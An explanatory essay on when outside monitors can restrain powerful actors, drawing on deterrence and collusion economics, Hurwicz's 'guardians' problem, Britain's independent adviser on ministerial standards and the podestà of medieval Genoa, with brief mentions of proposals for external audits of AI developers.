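# Trusted external monitors: when an outside party's authority over a powerful actor works and when it fails

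## What an external monitor is and what it needs

An external monitor is a person or body outside a powerful actor that examines what the actor does and reports, or acts, on what it finds. Examples include the accountant who checks a listed company's books, the examiner who reads a bank's loan files, the inspector who looks for another country's hidden weapons, and the outside researcher who tests an AI company's newest model. The monitored party is the actor being examined, such as a ruler, firm, state, agency or AI developer. Most monitors also have a backer who appoints them or enforces their findings, such as a court, a legislature, a regulator, a group of states or the voting public. Some monitors have restrained actors far stronger than themselves, while others with similar formal powers have changed very little.

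Economists explain the need for such people mainly by who has the relevant information. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the economics of law enforcement, point out that victims who know who harmed them can sue, as a customer can when a builder breaks a contract. When victims don't know, as with many breaches of environmental and safety rules, someone has to investigate. Inspections also make it possible to impose a penalty before any harm occurs. An inspector can find a chemical firm's substandard tank before it leaks, whereas if a court acts only after the leak, the damages may exceed the firm's assets. A penalty for the dangerous act can be smaller than a penalty for the harm and deter just as well, because the act only sometimes leads to the harm.

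Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI developers, that publication alone cannot let the public check these developers for itself, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. The same argument applies to banks and weapons laboratories. An external monitor is allowed to see the confidential details and reports its conclusion to the public without revealing them.

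Monitors differ from advisers, internal compliance offices and regulators that write rules. An adviser gives an opinion to the actor, who can ignore it in private, while a monitor's finding reaches somebody else or has effects of its own. An internal compliance office does much of the same checking as a monitor, often with better access, but the actor it examines pays its staff, and the chief executive can usually replace its head. A regulator that writes rules decides what counts as a violation, whereas a monitor measures conduct against an existing standard, such as a statute, a court order, a treaty or the company's own promises. Some bodies combine these roles. A banking regulator, for example, may write rules in one office and send out examiners from another, in which case only the examiners act as monitors.

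### Access, capability, independence, authority and trust

A monitor needs five things, and the survey that a buyer orders before purchasing a house involves all of them.

Access is what the monitor may see, enter, test and ask about, and for how long. A monitor cannot report on what it has no means of examining. Brundage and colleagues propose that the monitor of an AI developer have access to model internals, training processes, records of how the company makes decisions, and staff for interviews.

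A monitor's capability is the skill, staff, tools and time it needs to understand what it has access to. For example, a house buyer who inspects the loft himself may see dry rot and mistake it for dust.

Independence is the freedom to report an unwelcome finding without losing pay, a job, access or future work. A surveyor who gets most of his jobs through the agent selling the house has a reason to understate its defects. A monitor that spends years among the people it examines may also gradually adopt their interests or outlook, which is known in the literature on regulation as capture. To guard against both financial pressure and capture, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose financial ties, that companies accept standard terms of engagement so they cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and that people who move between the two sides observe a cooling-off period.

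Authority is the power to make a finding have consequences, whether that power belongs to the monitor or its backer. The surveyor's remark about the rafters matters because the mortgage lender can refuse the loan. Aghion and Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions and depends on who has the information. A board that has the right to dismiss the chief executive, but learns about the company only what the chief executive chooses to tell it, has formal authority but little real authority.

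Trust is a well-founded expectation, and a monitor needs it from two parties. The lender relies on the survey because it expects the surveyor to report truthfully, and the owner hands over the key because he expects the surveyor not to describe the locks to strangers. Brundage and colleagues likewise want auditors to have access deep enough to satisfy outsiders and secure enough to reassure the company. One method they suggest is to show the most sensitive material only to part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. The two kinds of trust can conflict, because if a monitor promises to keep too much secret, those it inspects will readily let it in, but the people who depend on its reports will have less and less reason to believe them.

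### Why the first four multiply

A violation has consequences for the violator only if several things happen in order. The monitor has to be in a position to see it, has to recognise it, has to report it, and the backer (or the monitor itself) has to act on the report. Each step presupposes the one before, so the overall chance is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(consequence) = P(sees) × P(recognises, given that it sees) × P(reports, given that it recognises) × P(someone acts, given the report)

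Access governs the first factor, capability the second, independence the third and authority the fourth. Accounting research has long used a shorter version. In 1981 DeAngelo defined audit quality as the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it, and *Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, lists this as one of the two most cited definitions. The four-step version splits discovery into seeing and recognising, and adds what happens after the report. Trust is not a separate factor because it works through the others. A monitored party that trusts the monitor to guard its secrets gives it more access, and a backer that trusts the monitor's word is more willing to act on it.

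Suppose a monitor has a 0.9 chance of being able to see a given violation, a 0.8 chance of recognising it and a 0.9 chance of reporting it, and there is a 0.9 chance that somebody acts on the report. The chance that the violation leads to action is the product of these four numbers, about 0.58, which is lower than any of them. If the monitored party pays the monitor, and the monitor wants to keep the contract, the chance of reporting might fall to 0.1. The product would then drop to about 0.065, even with the monitor's access, skill and legal powers unchanged.

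The effect of this on behaviour follows from the standard economic account of deterrence, which Polinsky and Shavell trace to Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and Gary Becker in 1968. A party that cares only about its average result will commit a violation when the gain exceeds the expected penalty, which is the probability of the penalty times its size. With a penalty of 10 (in the same units as the gain), the good monitor deters violations worth less than about 5.8, while the silenced monitor deters only those worth less than about 0.65.

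| Monitor | Sees | Recognises | Reports | Someone acts | Product | Gains deterred, penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four sound | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.58 | up to 5.8 |
| Reluctant to report | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.065 | up to 0.65 |
| Reluctant to report, with complete access | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.072 | up to 0.72 |

In the bottom row, giving the reluctant monitor full access raises the limit from 0.65 to 0.72, whereas raising its chance of reporting from 0.1 to 0.2 would double the limit. When an arrangement is weak, money spent on its strong factors is mostly wasted. A monitored party that wants to look open still has some reason to spend it there, because access and staff are easier to announce than independence.

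A government that cannot fix the weak factor might try to raise the penalty. Polinsky and Shavell give Bentham's formula, which sets the ideal fine at the harm divided by the probability of detection. Becker went further and argued that a government can deter offences just as well, for less money, by raising fines and cutting detection. In the example, the penalty would have to rise from 10 to 90 for the reluctant monitor to deter as much as the good one. The survey gives several reasons why this soon stops working. A fine cannot exceed what the offender owns. A small chance of a ruinous fine harms people who dislike risk, and society has to count that harm as a loss. And if every offence carries the maximum penalty, someone who has decided to release a little poison into the river faces no extra penalty for releasing a lot.

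Mistakes in the other direction weaken deterrence as well. What deters is the gap between how violators fare and how compliers fare, so a monitor that sometimes accuses the innocent narrows the gap from below. Polinsky and Shavell write p for the probability of detection, f for the fine, εA for the chance that a violator wrongly goes free and εC for the chance that a complier is wrongly convicted. A violation worth g then pays only if

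g > p(1 − εA − εC)f

and the two errors enter in the same way. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) draw out the implication: as far as deterrence goes, the standard theory treats convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one as equivalent. Outside that formula the two differ somewhat, since wrongful convictions also drive people away from legitimate activity, and the fear of them can lead firms to take wasteful precautions.

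False alarms do the most damage when the monitor is already weak. If compliers suffer the penalty of 10 with probability 0.05, the good monitor still deters violations worth up to about 5.3. The reluctant monitor's limit falls from 0.65 to about 0.15, where honesty has almost no advantage over cheating.

This calculation is a simplification, and rough in places. The four factors affect one another: a monitor that watches its backer shelve one report after another will probably stop writing frank ones, and a monitored party that knows where the monitor looks will put things elsewhere. The calculation also covers only one visit. If a monitor with a 0.065 chance of catching a violation made ten independent visits, it would catch a continuing violation a little under half the time. But a monitor that keeps silent for fear of losing its contract will have the same fear next year, so repeated visits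 help much less than that. Monitors can also be useful for more than deterrence, since a company that complies may want a credible outsider to confirm it so that customers and insurers will deal with it.

Usually nobody can measure the four probabilities separately, but for large American companies there is an estimate of how much wrongdoing comes to light. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) studied the former clients of Arthur Andersen, which came under unusually close scrutiny after the accounting firm collapsed. If those clients had been about as honest as other firms, the extra fraud found among them indicates how much stays hidden elsewhere. They estimate that 10% of large listed firms are committing securities fraud in an average year, and that only a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times, even though these companies all had auditors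 and a market regulator. Their estimate of the undetected share is a lower bound, since even close scrutiny misses some fraud.

### The price of silence

The multiplication takes the chance of reporting as given. Economists have also asked what determines it, usually starting from a model that Jean Tirole circulated in 1985 and published in 1986. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) took the ordinary theory of an employer and a worker and put a third person between them.

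The worker, or agent, knows how easy his work is, but the employer, or principal, sees only how much he produces. When the work is easy, he can produce a normal amount with little effort and still be paid as if he had worked hard. The supervisor sometimes obtains evidence of how easy the work is, which lets the principal stop paying for effort the worker didn't make. This evidence is "hard", which *Monitoring and Collusion with “Soft” Information* (1999) explains as verifiable but hideable, meaning that the supervisor can present it or suppress it but cannot forge it.

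Suppose the agent would lose 5 if the evidence reached the principal. He will then pay the supervisor up to 5 to suppress it, and both will be better off unless the supervisor gains at least 5 by reporting. The model's central condition is therefore that reporting must be worth at least as much to the supervisor as the agent would pay for silence. Tirole concludes that coalitions of this kind can greatly reduce both the effort that goes into supervision and the information that travels up a hierarchy.

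The condition is expensive to meet. If the principal has to pay the supervisor 5 for evidence that saves her 5, she gains nothing by employing him. According to *Monitoring and Collusion with “Soft” Information*, in a later version of Tirole's model, where the parties are indifferent to risk and there are limits on how much anyone can lose, the principal gains from a supervisor with hard evidence when side payments have transaction costs. Bribes have such costs because they need secrecy, they risk prosecution, and the briber can't go to court if the supervisor takes the money and reports anyway. If a bribe that costs the agent 5 is worth only 3 to the supervisor, a reward of 3 is enough and the principal keeps 2. Laws against bribery, rotation of inspectors and bans on later employment all make it harder to buy the supervisor's silence, which lowers the reward the principal must pay for honest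 reports.

Little of this requires a cash bribe. Under the auditee-pays model, the monitored party chooses and pays its own auditor, so next year's fee serves as the side payment, which is legal, routine and easy to deliver. A randomised experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat tested the effects of changing that arrangement.

A monitor can also collude without lying. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to a supervisor who is paid in advance to stop looking. The paper finds that the principal can disregard this danger in some conditions, broadly where supervision readily yields information. Where it does not, the arrangement is hard to expose because there is no suppressed report to find. In the multiplication, this failure of independence appears as a low chance of seeing or recognising, which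 an outsider may well attribute to a lack of staff.

Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, applied the idea to company audits. In their model, shareholders use auditors' reports to deal with a manager who knows more than they do, but the audits are imperfect, so the auditor and manager have room to collude. Making up for weak monitoring with heavy penalties has a drawback in this model, because the more severely the shareholders punish the manager, the more he will pay the auditor to keep quiet and the more it costs to prevent collusion. In the earlier example, raising the penalty from 10 to 90 might therefore push the chance of reporting even below 0.1. Kofman and Lawarree find that the inefficiency persists even when audits are free and punishments have no upper limit.

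Their remedy combines internal auditors, who cost nothing in the model but may collude, with external auditors, who cost money but do not collude. Sending an external auditor every time would be wasteful, so the best contract may send one at random. To illustrate with numbers that are not theirs, suppose the manager offers the internal auditor 5 for silence, and the internal auditor loses 20 if the external one catches the collusion. An external visit one time in four then creates an expected loss of 5, which cancels the gain from the bribe. Many real systems similarly combine routine checks by insiders with occasional unannounced checks by outsiders. But the model assumes that external auditors are incorruptible, so it cannot show whether real ones would stay honest when they have fees, careers and continued access to lose.

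A companion paper, Kofman and Lawarree's *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (1996), drops the assumption that anyone can be bribed. Some auditors are honest and some are not, and the principal cannot tell them apart. To stop the dishonest ones from taking bribes, she has to offer a reward for refusing, and the honest ones, who would have refused anyway, collect it too. If she doesn't offer the reward, the dishonest auditors take bribes and weaken deterrence. A principal who could recognise honest people in advance would avoid this dilemma, which is one reason backers care so much about the character of the person they appoint.

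### Who guards the guardians

If a monitor needs watching, then presumably so does whoever watches the monitor. Hurwicz (2007) discusses this problem in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* He takes it from the Roman satirist Juvenal, who said that setting guards over a wife is useless because no one can trust the guards. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon calls it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. Applied to institutions, Juvenal's remark leads to an infinite regress, since each level of guardians needs another above it, and Hurwicz concedes that infinitely many guardians are not usually available.

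Hurwicz restates the problem as one about games. An institution's rules list the legal moves, but people also have illegal ones, and the "true game" includes both. Enforcement succeeds when the consequences in the true game make illegal moves less attractive than legal ones. Guardians are also players, whose legal moves include reporting violations and whose illegal moves include taking bribes. Showing that an arrangement would work if everyone followed the rules therefore proves little. He adds that people who normally obey the law may lose out by continuing to obey it when everyone around them has stopped.

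Hurwicz answers that the regress can end in more than one way. Voters can act as guardians of last resort. If the supervisors of a corrupt agency hold elective office, citizens can vote them out, and supervisors who know this have a reason to keep the agency honest. Three guards can also watch one another in a circle, with the first watching the treasure as well as the third guard. Ambition alone may be enough. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a percentage up through successive levels of supervisors, until some senior judicial officials set up a sting operation. The arrests advanced those officials' careers and protected them from blame, and he sees no need to credit them with any higher motive.

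Hurwicz supports these answers with what he calls casual empiricism, and each depends on a condition that may fail. Voters can punish only what they hear about, so that answer depends on the monitor's access and its freedom to report. The circle works, as he says, if being watched really does make guards behave honestly, but three guards who can watch one another can also agree to share the treasure. Ambitious people have reason to expose wrongdoing when exposure is popular. Hurwicz grants that some rules can't be enforced in a given society and mentions Prohibition as a likely example. He does show that Juvenal's pessimism does not follow from self-interest alone, because an arrangement with a finite number of self-interested guardians can hold.

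He also believed that some people's own standards rule out corruption, and he coined the word "intervenors" for those among them who have the power, money, charisma or public respect to discourage misconduct by the guardians below them. Such people are rare, he thought, "but not non-existent", and well-functioning societies try to find their judges and rulers among them. An intervenor needs no reward for refusing a bribe, so relying on her costs much less than relying on the supervisor in Tirole's model. But this quality belongs to the person, so a government that turns her job into a permanent post can define its powers and salary, but must still find someone like her when she leaves.

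## One trusted person: Britain's adviser on ministers and Italy's hired governors

Hurwicz thought that intervenors were rare. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, imagined one working under ideal conditions in his novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, serialised online from 2010 to 2015. Near the end, the villain, Voldemort, acts on a prophecy that eleven-year-old Harry may destroy the world. He forces Harry to swear an Unbreakable Vow, a magical promise that Harry cannot break. Under the vow, Harry must take no chances with the world's survival. If obeying it ever seems likely to destroy the world, he may set it aside on that point, but only after he fully explains the matter to a trusted friend and she honestly agrees.

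In the next scene Harry tells Voldemort that he may be able to think of ways to destroy the world. Describing them could cause the disaster or help to prevent it. Under the vow, Harry can't decide which by himself, so he says he would need to wake his friend Hermione Granger and ask her. Voldemort won't allow it, but he has no reason to doubt what Harry says about the vow, because they are speaking Parseltongue, the snake language, and nobody can lie in it.

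The arrangement works because of conditions that are hard to find outside fiction. Harry has spent most of a school year with Hermione, a long time for an eleven-year-old, and he knows how she reasons and what she would refuse to do. The vow makes him tell her everything relevant. Her agreement counts only if she means it. The vow needs no court or police force to enforce it, because Harry cannot act against it even if he wants to.

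The vow still has a gap because it works through Harry's own judgement. Later in the scene he threatens to set off a huge explosion, and Voldemort protests that the vow must stop him because Harry can't be sure how large it would be. But Harry has estimated the size and is reasonably certain that the world would survive, so the vow neither stops him nor requires him to ask Hermione. A monitor is little help against a person's confident mistakes if that person decides when to consult the monitor. Sealing a vow also requires a third wizard to give up part of his own magic permanently. Governments have no such vow, so one that wants a trusted friend for its ministers has to rely on publicity, law and the goodwill of whoever appoints the friend.

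### Britain's adviser on ministers

British ministers are subject to the Ministerial Code, rules that each prime minister issues on matters such as conflicts of interest and the treatment of civil servants. Tony Blair created the post of independent adviser on the code in 2006, according to *Independent adviser on ministerial standards*, a guide by the Institute for Government, a London think tank. The adviser examines alleged breaches and reports to the prime minister, who decides whether the minister stays. Neither the code nor the adviser has a basis in law. The prime minister writes the rules, appoints the adviser and decides whether to act on the adviser's findings, and may also be the person under examination.

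For most of the post's history, the adviser could not begin an inquiry unless the prime minister asked for one. In 2020 Boris Johnson asked for an inquiry into complaints that Priti Patel, the home secretary, had bullied officials. Sir Alex Allan, a former senior civil servant who had been adviser since 2011, reported that her behaviour had at times amounted to bullying in its effect. He concluded that she had broken the code, even if unintentionally. Johnson decided that she had not broken it and kept her in office. Allan resigned the same day. The FDA, the union for senior civil servants, challenged Johnson's decision in the High Court and lost. Allan had found and reported a breach, but no one would act on his report once Johnson disagreed with it.

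Johnson left the post empty for about five months before appointing Lord Geidt, formerly the Queen's private secretary, in April 2021. Geidt first examined who had paid for redecorating Johnson's Downing Street flat, and concluded that Johnson had been unwise but had not broken the code. That December the Electoral Commission, which regulates party funding and had been investigating the same payments, described messages between Johnson and a donor that Geidt had never seen. Johnson explained that he had changed his phone. Geidt complained in writing about the missing evidence but kept to his conclusion. The commission has a legal power to demand documents, whereas Geidt had depended on what Downing Street gave him.

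Geidt resigned in June 2022. The Institute for Government attributes this to months of strain over gatherings held in Downing Street during the Covid lockdowns ("partygate"), and finally to a dispute about trade policy and international law. Geidt wrote that Johnson had asked for his view on measures that risked a deliberate breach of the code. In effect, Johnson was asking the monitor to approve a breach in advance. No law required anyone to fill the post, and it stayed empty for six months, including Liz Truss's seven weeks as prime minister that autumn. On 22 December Rishi Sunak appointed Sir Laurie Magnus, who came from the corporate world and stayed on when Labour's Keir Starmer took office in 2024.

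In November 2024 Starmer issued a code that allows the adviser, Magnus, to start an investigation without the prime minister's agreement, which he had needed under the previous rules. At least on paper, this closed the gap that Harry's explosion slipped through. The terms of reference, reprinted in the annual report of the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards (2026), require him only to notify the prime minister in writing first. Ministers must give him the information he reasonably needs, and he may recommend a penalty and insist that the government publish his advice. The prime minister still decides whether a minister remains in office.

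Magnus told MPs in January 2026 that he had never yet had cause to use his new power to open an inquiry on his own initiative (Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee, *The Work of the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards*, 2026, hearing transcript). He thought the power deterred misconduct to some extent and made ministers take his questions seriously. That is plausible but hard to check, since the public cannot see what ministers decided not to do. The power may also have encouraged ministers to request inquiries into themselves, because a minister who expects an inquiry anyway looks better for having requested it.

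Both of the best-known cases of 2025 began that way. In January, Tulip Siddiq, a Treasury minister, referred herself after investigators in Bangladesh named her in a corruption inquiry into the family of her aunt, the country's deposed prime minister. Magnus found no evidence of impropriety and no breach of the code, though the records he could obtain were incomplete. He thought it regrettable that she had not been more alert to how her family's connections might damage her reputation and the government's, and he suggested that Starmer consider her responsibilities in that light. She resigned the same day.

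Angela Rayner, the deputy prime minister, referred herself to Magnus on 3 September 2025 over the tax she had paid on a flat in Hove. He reported two days later that she had acted with integrity but had broken the code by not seeking the specialist tax advice her lawyers had recommended. She resigned that day. The Institute for Government observed at the time that Rayner had long presented herself as the Conservatives' fiercest critic on ethics and that Labour had promised in opposition to strengthen the system. Starmer would have found it very awkward to overrule his adviser, whereas Johnson had apparently judged that he could withstand the consequences of overruling his. Magnus's authority came more from these political circumstances than from any new legal power.

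The adviser's remit is also narrow. In February 2026 Starmer asked him about Josh Simons, a junior minister. In *Letter from the Independent Adviser to the Prime Minister*, Magnus (2026) pointed out that he could consider only ministers' conduct in office, although some of the allegations concerned earlier events. Simons resigned the day after Magnus gave his advice. On 12 March Alex Burghart, an opposition frontbencher, asked for an investigation of Starmer himself. Starmer had made Peter Mandelson ambassador to the United States and dismissed him in September 2025, after more details emerged of Mandelson's ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Magnus (2026) replied to Burghart within a day that the evidence already before Parliament gave no basis for an inquiry under the code.

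The adviser may well have been right to stay out, since Parliament was already examining the matter. But Wingate reports in *PM says political culture since Mandelson appointment has not changed enough* that the Mandelson affair played a significant part in Starmer's eventual resignation. The adviser had no part in resolving the largest question about a prime minister's judgement to arise during his term, and nobody was responsible for reviewing his decision to stay out.

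Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 (Quinn, 2026, *Burnham announces slate of new ministers*). Three days earlier, Penman (2026), the general secretary of the FDA, had reminded him in a letter, *Ministerial Code*, that he would be publishing his own version of the code. The revision history of the Cabinet Office's *Ministerial Code* (2010) lists no version by Burnham, and its latest entry is a small correction of 29 June. A prime minister must consult the adviser before amending the code but does not need the adviser's consent, so Burnham or any successor could remove the adviser's power to start inquiries as easily as Starmer granted it.

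The Ethics and Integrity Commission, which Starmer's government set up in October 2025 to watch over standards in public life, made 37 recommendations in its first major report. They cover lobbying, ministers' financial declarations and the jobs people take after leaving government, according to Durrant's *Andy Burnham can make his immediate mark on ethics in public life*. On 13 October 2026 the commission published its *Annual Letter to the Prime Minister on the health of ethical standards*, which urged Burnham to speed up reform. The adviser now has more powers than Allan had in 2020, but still no law protects the post.

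### The podestà

Medieval Italian cities relied on one person to govern as well as monitor. In the twelfth century, many towns in northern and central Italy governed themselves as communes, whose leading families kept armed followers and fought over public office. Late in the century, many of these towns began hiring a podestà, an outsider who came for a year or less to lead the administration, command the town's forces and run its courts. He faced a severe form of the monitor's problem, because the families he had to restrain were much stronger than he was.

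The economic historian Avner Greif explains how this could work in *On the Political Foundations of the Late Medieval Commercial Revolution* (1994) and *Institutions and the Path to the Modern Economy* (2006). His main example is Genoa, whose elected leaders, the consuls, came from its great families. Competition for the consulate helped to cause civil wars in the 1160s and again from 1189. In 1191 the Genoese tried a podestà, Manegoldo of Brescia. When members of a noble family murdered a rival, Manegoldo rode out with armed men and destroyed a house belonging to the killers' family. The Genoese went back to consuls the next year, and the fighting resumed. In 1194 the emperor Henry VI, who needed Genoese ships to conquer Sicily, pressured the clans into accepting a podestà again, and this time the office lasted.

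The rules varied by city, but Greif's account of Genoa gives a good idea of them. The podestà had to be a foreigner, which in practice meant a man from another Italian city. A council with members from different districts selected him, so that no single clan could easily control the choice. He brought two judges, twenty soldiers and his own servants, so the people who carried out his orders owed nothing to the local families. Neither he nor his close relatives could buy property, marry or do business in Genoa, and the rules discouraged him even from socialising with the Genoese. His son could not succeed him. At the end of his year he had to stay for about two weeks while auditors examined his conduct, and they could fine him. After leaving, he could not return for several years.

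His pay was also very high. Many podestàs worked in one city after another, so a man who left Genoa with a bad audit might lose future income as well as pay a fine. Unlike the surveyor who depends on the seller's agent, a podestà got his next job from a different city, which had no stake in Genoa's quarrels.

Greif uses game theory to ask why a clan would put up with such a man and why the man would do his job. The podestà has to be strong enough to tip a fight between clans but too weak to rule alone. In a simplified version of the argument, the larger force always wins. Call the strength of the stronger clan a, that of the weaker clan b and that of the podestà p. The arrangement then requires

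a − b < p < b

If p is larger than a − b, the podestà and the weaker clan can together defeat the stronger one. If p is smaller than b, either clan can defeat him if he tries to take the city. Suppose the clans have strengths of 10 and 8, and the podestà has a strength of 4. Without him, the stronger clan wins a war by 10 to 8. If he joins the weaker clan, the stronger one loses by 12 to 10, so it has no reason to attack. Alone, he would lose to either clan.

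The podestà must also want to fight. In Greif's account, he cannot expect his wage if one clan takes the city, which gives him a reason to defend the clan under attack. The attackers might offer him more to stand aside, but he knows that after winning they would be stronger than he is and could refuse to pay. In the later version of Tirole's model, the employer gained from a supervisor because bribes had costs. The podestà's weakness similarly discourages bribery, because he cannot enforce a corrupt bargain. If he had a large army, he could insist on the bribe, and the clans would have more to fear from him.

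The same calculation affects how a podestà judges crimes. If he set out to destroy an offender's whole clan, he would remove the balance between clans that made him useful, and every clan would have grounds to fear him. He does better to punish the offender and leave the clan's overall strength alone. He therefore has a selfish reason for restraint as well as for firmness, so the Genoese did not have to find an exceptionally virtuous man every year.

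Genoa used the system, with interruptions, for about a century and a half. Greif thinks it contained the rivalry between clans without ending it, since each family still had a reason to build up strength in case the balance failed. A podestà cannot help once the stronger clan is at least twice as strong as the weaker, because no value of p then satisfies both conditions in the inequality above. A podestà strong enough to save the weaker clan could then also overpower it.

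In several other cities the office became a route to permanent rule. Ezzelino da Romano first served as podestà of Verona in 1226 with the support of one of its factions, and he dominated the city for most of the next three decades. After he died in 1259, the Veronese chose Mastino della Scala, a local man, as podestà. Mastino later became captain of the people, another of the city's leading offices, and his family ruled Verona until 1387. In Cremona, Oberto Pallavicino arrived as podestà around 1250 and held power as lord until the 1260s. These men kept the title or built on it after the safeguards had gone. Mastino was not an outsider, Ezzelino and Pallavicino did not leave after a short term, and all three had the backing of a powerful faction.

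### Why trust in one person transfers poorly

In *Production of Trust* (1986), the sociologist Lynne Zucker distinguished three kinds of trust at work in these cases by their source. Process-based trust comes from past dealings, as when a shopkeeper gives credit to a customer of ten years. Characteristic-based trust depends on who somebody is, for instance a member of the same family or ethnic group. Institutional trust is tied to formal structures such as professional qualifications, insurance and regulation, and lets people deal with strangers.

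Zucker applied this to the United States between 1840 and 1920, when immigration, movement within the country and frequent business failures forced more and more people to deal with strangers unlike themselves. She argued that familiarity could no longer support enough trust for the economy, so Americans built institutions that produced it in other ways, including professional licensing and financial intermediaries. Her account is about commerce, but it helps explain why the public may not be satisfied with an arrangement that two friends accept.

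Hermione has process-based trust from Harry. Magnus has something similar from prime ministers, and he told the MPs that a prime minister must be able to appoint somebody he trusts and can talk to openly. Simon Hoare, who chaired the hearing, asked what would prevent a bad prime minister from appointing Al Capone. Magnus said he had been shortlisted and interviewed for the post, but MPs had questioned him only after his appointment. Closeness to the prime minister helps the monitor gain access, but it also gives everyone else a reason to wonder about his independence. A voter cannot observe their private conversations or judge whether their friendliness makes him franker or more lenient.

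| | British adviser | Podestà of Genoa |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses him | The prime minister | A council from different districts |
| Length of term | About five years, not renewable | One year |
| Ties to those he examines | The prime minister's personal trust | Bans on local property, marriage and trade |
| Staff | A secretariat of civil servants | Two judges, twenty soldiers and servants from outside |
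| Check on his own conduct | Published advice and questions from MPs | An audit and possible fines before he leaves |

Trust in a particular person also ends when that person leaves. Magnus repeatedly told the committee that he could make the role work at present, citing his good relations with two prime ministers. A successor will start without those relations, and so will Magnus under a new prime minister. The Genoese replaced their podestà every year and expected the next man to be a stranger. They relied on his pay, his small force and his fear of the audit, and they could recreate these conditions for his successor. In Zucker's terms, they had moved much of their trust from the man to the office, though the reputation he had earned in other cities also helped.

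A lone monitor is also easy to overrule or remove. When Johnson rejected Allan's finding, he had to overcome only one man's objection, and afterwards the post was vacant. In Italian cities the danger was physical. In 1252 the Romans hired Brancaleone degli Andalò of Bologna for an office much like a podestà's, and he insisted that leading Roman families first send hostages to his home city. When his enemies imprisoned him three years later, the Bolognese used the hostages to get him out.

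Suppose that any one monitor has a 0.3 chance of giving in to pressure. If a panel of three decides by majority and its members yield independently, the chance that at least two give in is about 0.22, a modest improvement. If any member can publish a dissent, the panel stays silent only if all three give in, and the chance of that is 0.027. Most of the gain therefore comes from the right to dissent in public. The gain also depends on the members being independent, and if one person chose all three for their loyalty, the panel might be no safer than a single monitor.

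A single adviser also has limited time and expertise. Magnus reviews the private interests of all serving ministers, about 120 at a time. Since October 2025 he has also advised former ministers on new jobs, and he handled 61 applications in less than six months. When an MP asked what he would change about the system, he said he needed more time. He has no team to check ministers' accounts of their meetings and relies on their private offices to notice conflicts. He must judge subjects ranging from bullying to property tax, and nobody is expert in all of them. Other posts that rely on one expert's standing, such as Zico Kolter's as chair of OpenAI's safety committee, face the same difficulty.

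One person's mistakes are also hard to correct from within. Magnus called himself a "solo operator" at the hearing and said he encourages his secretariat to challenge him, since he might otherwise go too far, but his staff cannot overrule him. A gap in Geidt's inquiry into the flat came to light because a separate body with legal powers happened to be investigating the same payments. Genoa's auditors could fine a podestà for what he had done wrong, but only after his year in power was over.

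### The case for one person

A defender of the single monitor can reply that institutions fail too. When many offices share a task, each can assume that another is handling the difficult part. Wingate describes government documents in which officials offered a "light touch" approach to Mandelson's conflicts of interest before his posting to Washington. On the day Mandelson was dismissed, a security official wrote that vetting looked mainly at a candidate's close contacts of recent years and was not meant to cover a whole life. Each office could say that it had done its part. If one named person had been required to declare Mandelson fit for the post, that person would at least have had a reason to ask about older friendships.

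Institutions can also fall under the control of those they are supposed to check. *The Law of Constitutional Capture* (Claus, 2025) describes how elected leaders take over courts and other accountability bodies while leaving their outward forms in place. It cites the legal scholars Rosalind Dixon and David Landau, who distinguish between curbing such a body by reducing its powers and packing it with supporters. Curbing usually neutralises the body, whereas packing can let the leader use it against opponents. Capture can also be unintentional, as the experience of examiners who work for years inside the same bank suggests.

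Claus does not take this as an argument for relying on individuals. He thinks democracies are vulnerable mainly because they have a single chief executive, around whom personal loyalty can grow until it replaces the formal rules. He therefore wants power shared within institutions as well as between them. His subject is rulers, so the argument applies only loosely to monitors with no power to command. He also recalls that Thomas Becket defied Henry II, the king who had promoted him. Allan likewise served at the pleasure of prime ministers and still gave one of them unwelcome advice.

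The British cases offer evidence for and against relying on one person. Allan's resignation showed the public that he disagreed strongly enough to leave. A committee that quietly settled on softer wording would not have revealed such disagreement. One person can also act quickly, as Magnus did when he decided a deputy prime minister's case in two days. But Allan could resign only once, and his resignation neither removed Patel nor gave the next adviser more power over Johnson.

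For comparison, in April 2022 the House of Commons asked its Committee of Privileges to examine whether Johnson had misled MPs about the lockdown gatherings. The chair, Chris Bryant, stood aside because he had already criticised Johnson in public, and Harriet Harman took over. Four of the seven members belonged to Johnson's party. In June 2023 the committee reported that he had deliberately misled the House. He had left Parliament a few days earlier, after seeing its provisional conclusions. The committee could lose its chair and still finish, which Allan's office could not have done. However, the inquiry took fourteen months, and Johnson was no longer prime minister when the committee reported, so it never had to restrain him at the height of his power.

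Genoa is better evidence for the defender. The consuls were a group, and the group failed because its members belonged to the clans fighting over the city. Adding more consuls from the same families would not have made them neutral, and one well-paid stranger did better. But Greif also compares Genoa with Venice, where councils limited the doge, the elected head of state, and made it hard for any one clan to dominate. That system outlasted Genoa's by centuries. Sharing authority seems to work where no faction controls who joins.

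The podestà is a poor example of personal trust, because the Genoese gave him great power but designed the office so that they had to trust him as little as possible. Britain's system depends far more on public trust in the adviser, though he has far less power. Britain could easily copy some of Genoa's methods. Magnus's single term already resembles them, because he cannot hope for reappointment. A law could require the prime minister to fill a vacancy within a fixed time, and Parliament could examine a candidate before the appointment takes effect.

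Hoare suggested a hearing of that kind for the next adviser. Magnus declined to give an opinion but said he hoped to hand over to someone who had the committee's confidence. His term ends in about December 2027, and under the present rules the prime minister chooses his successor.

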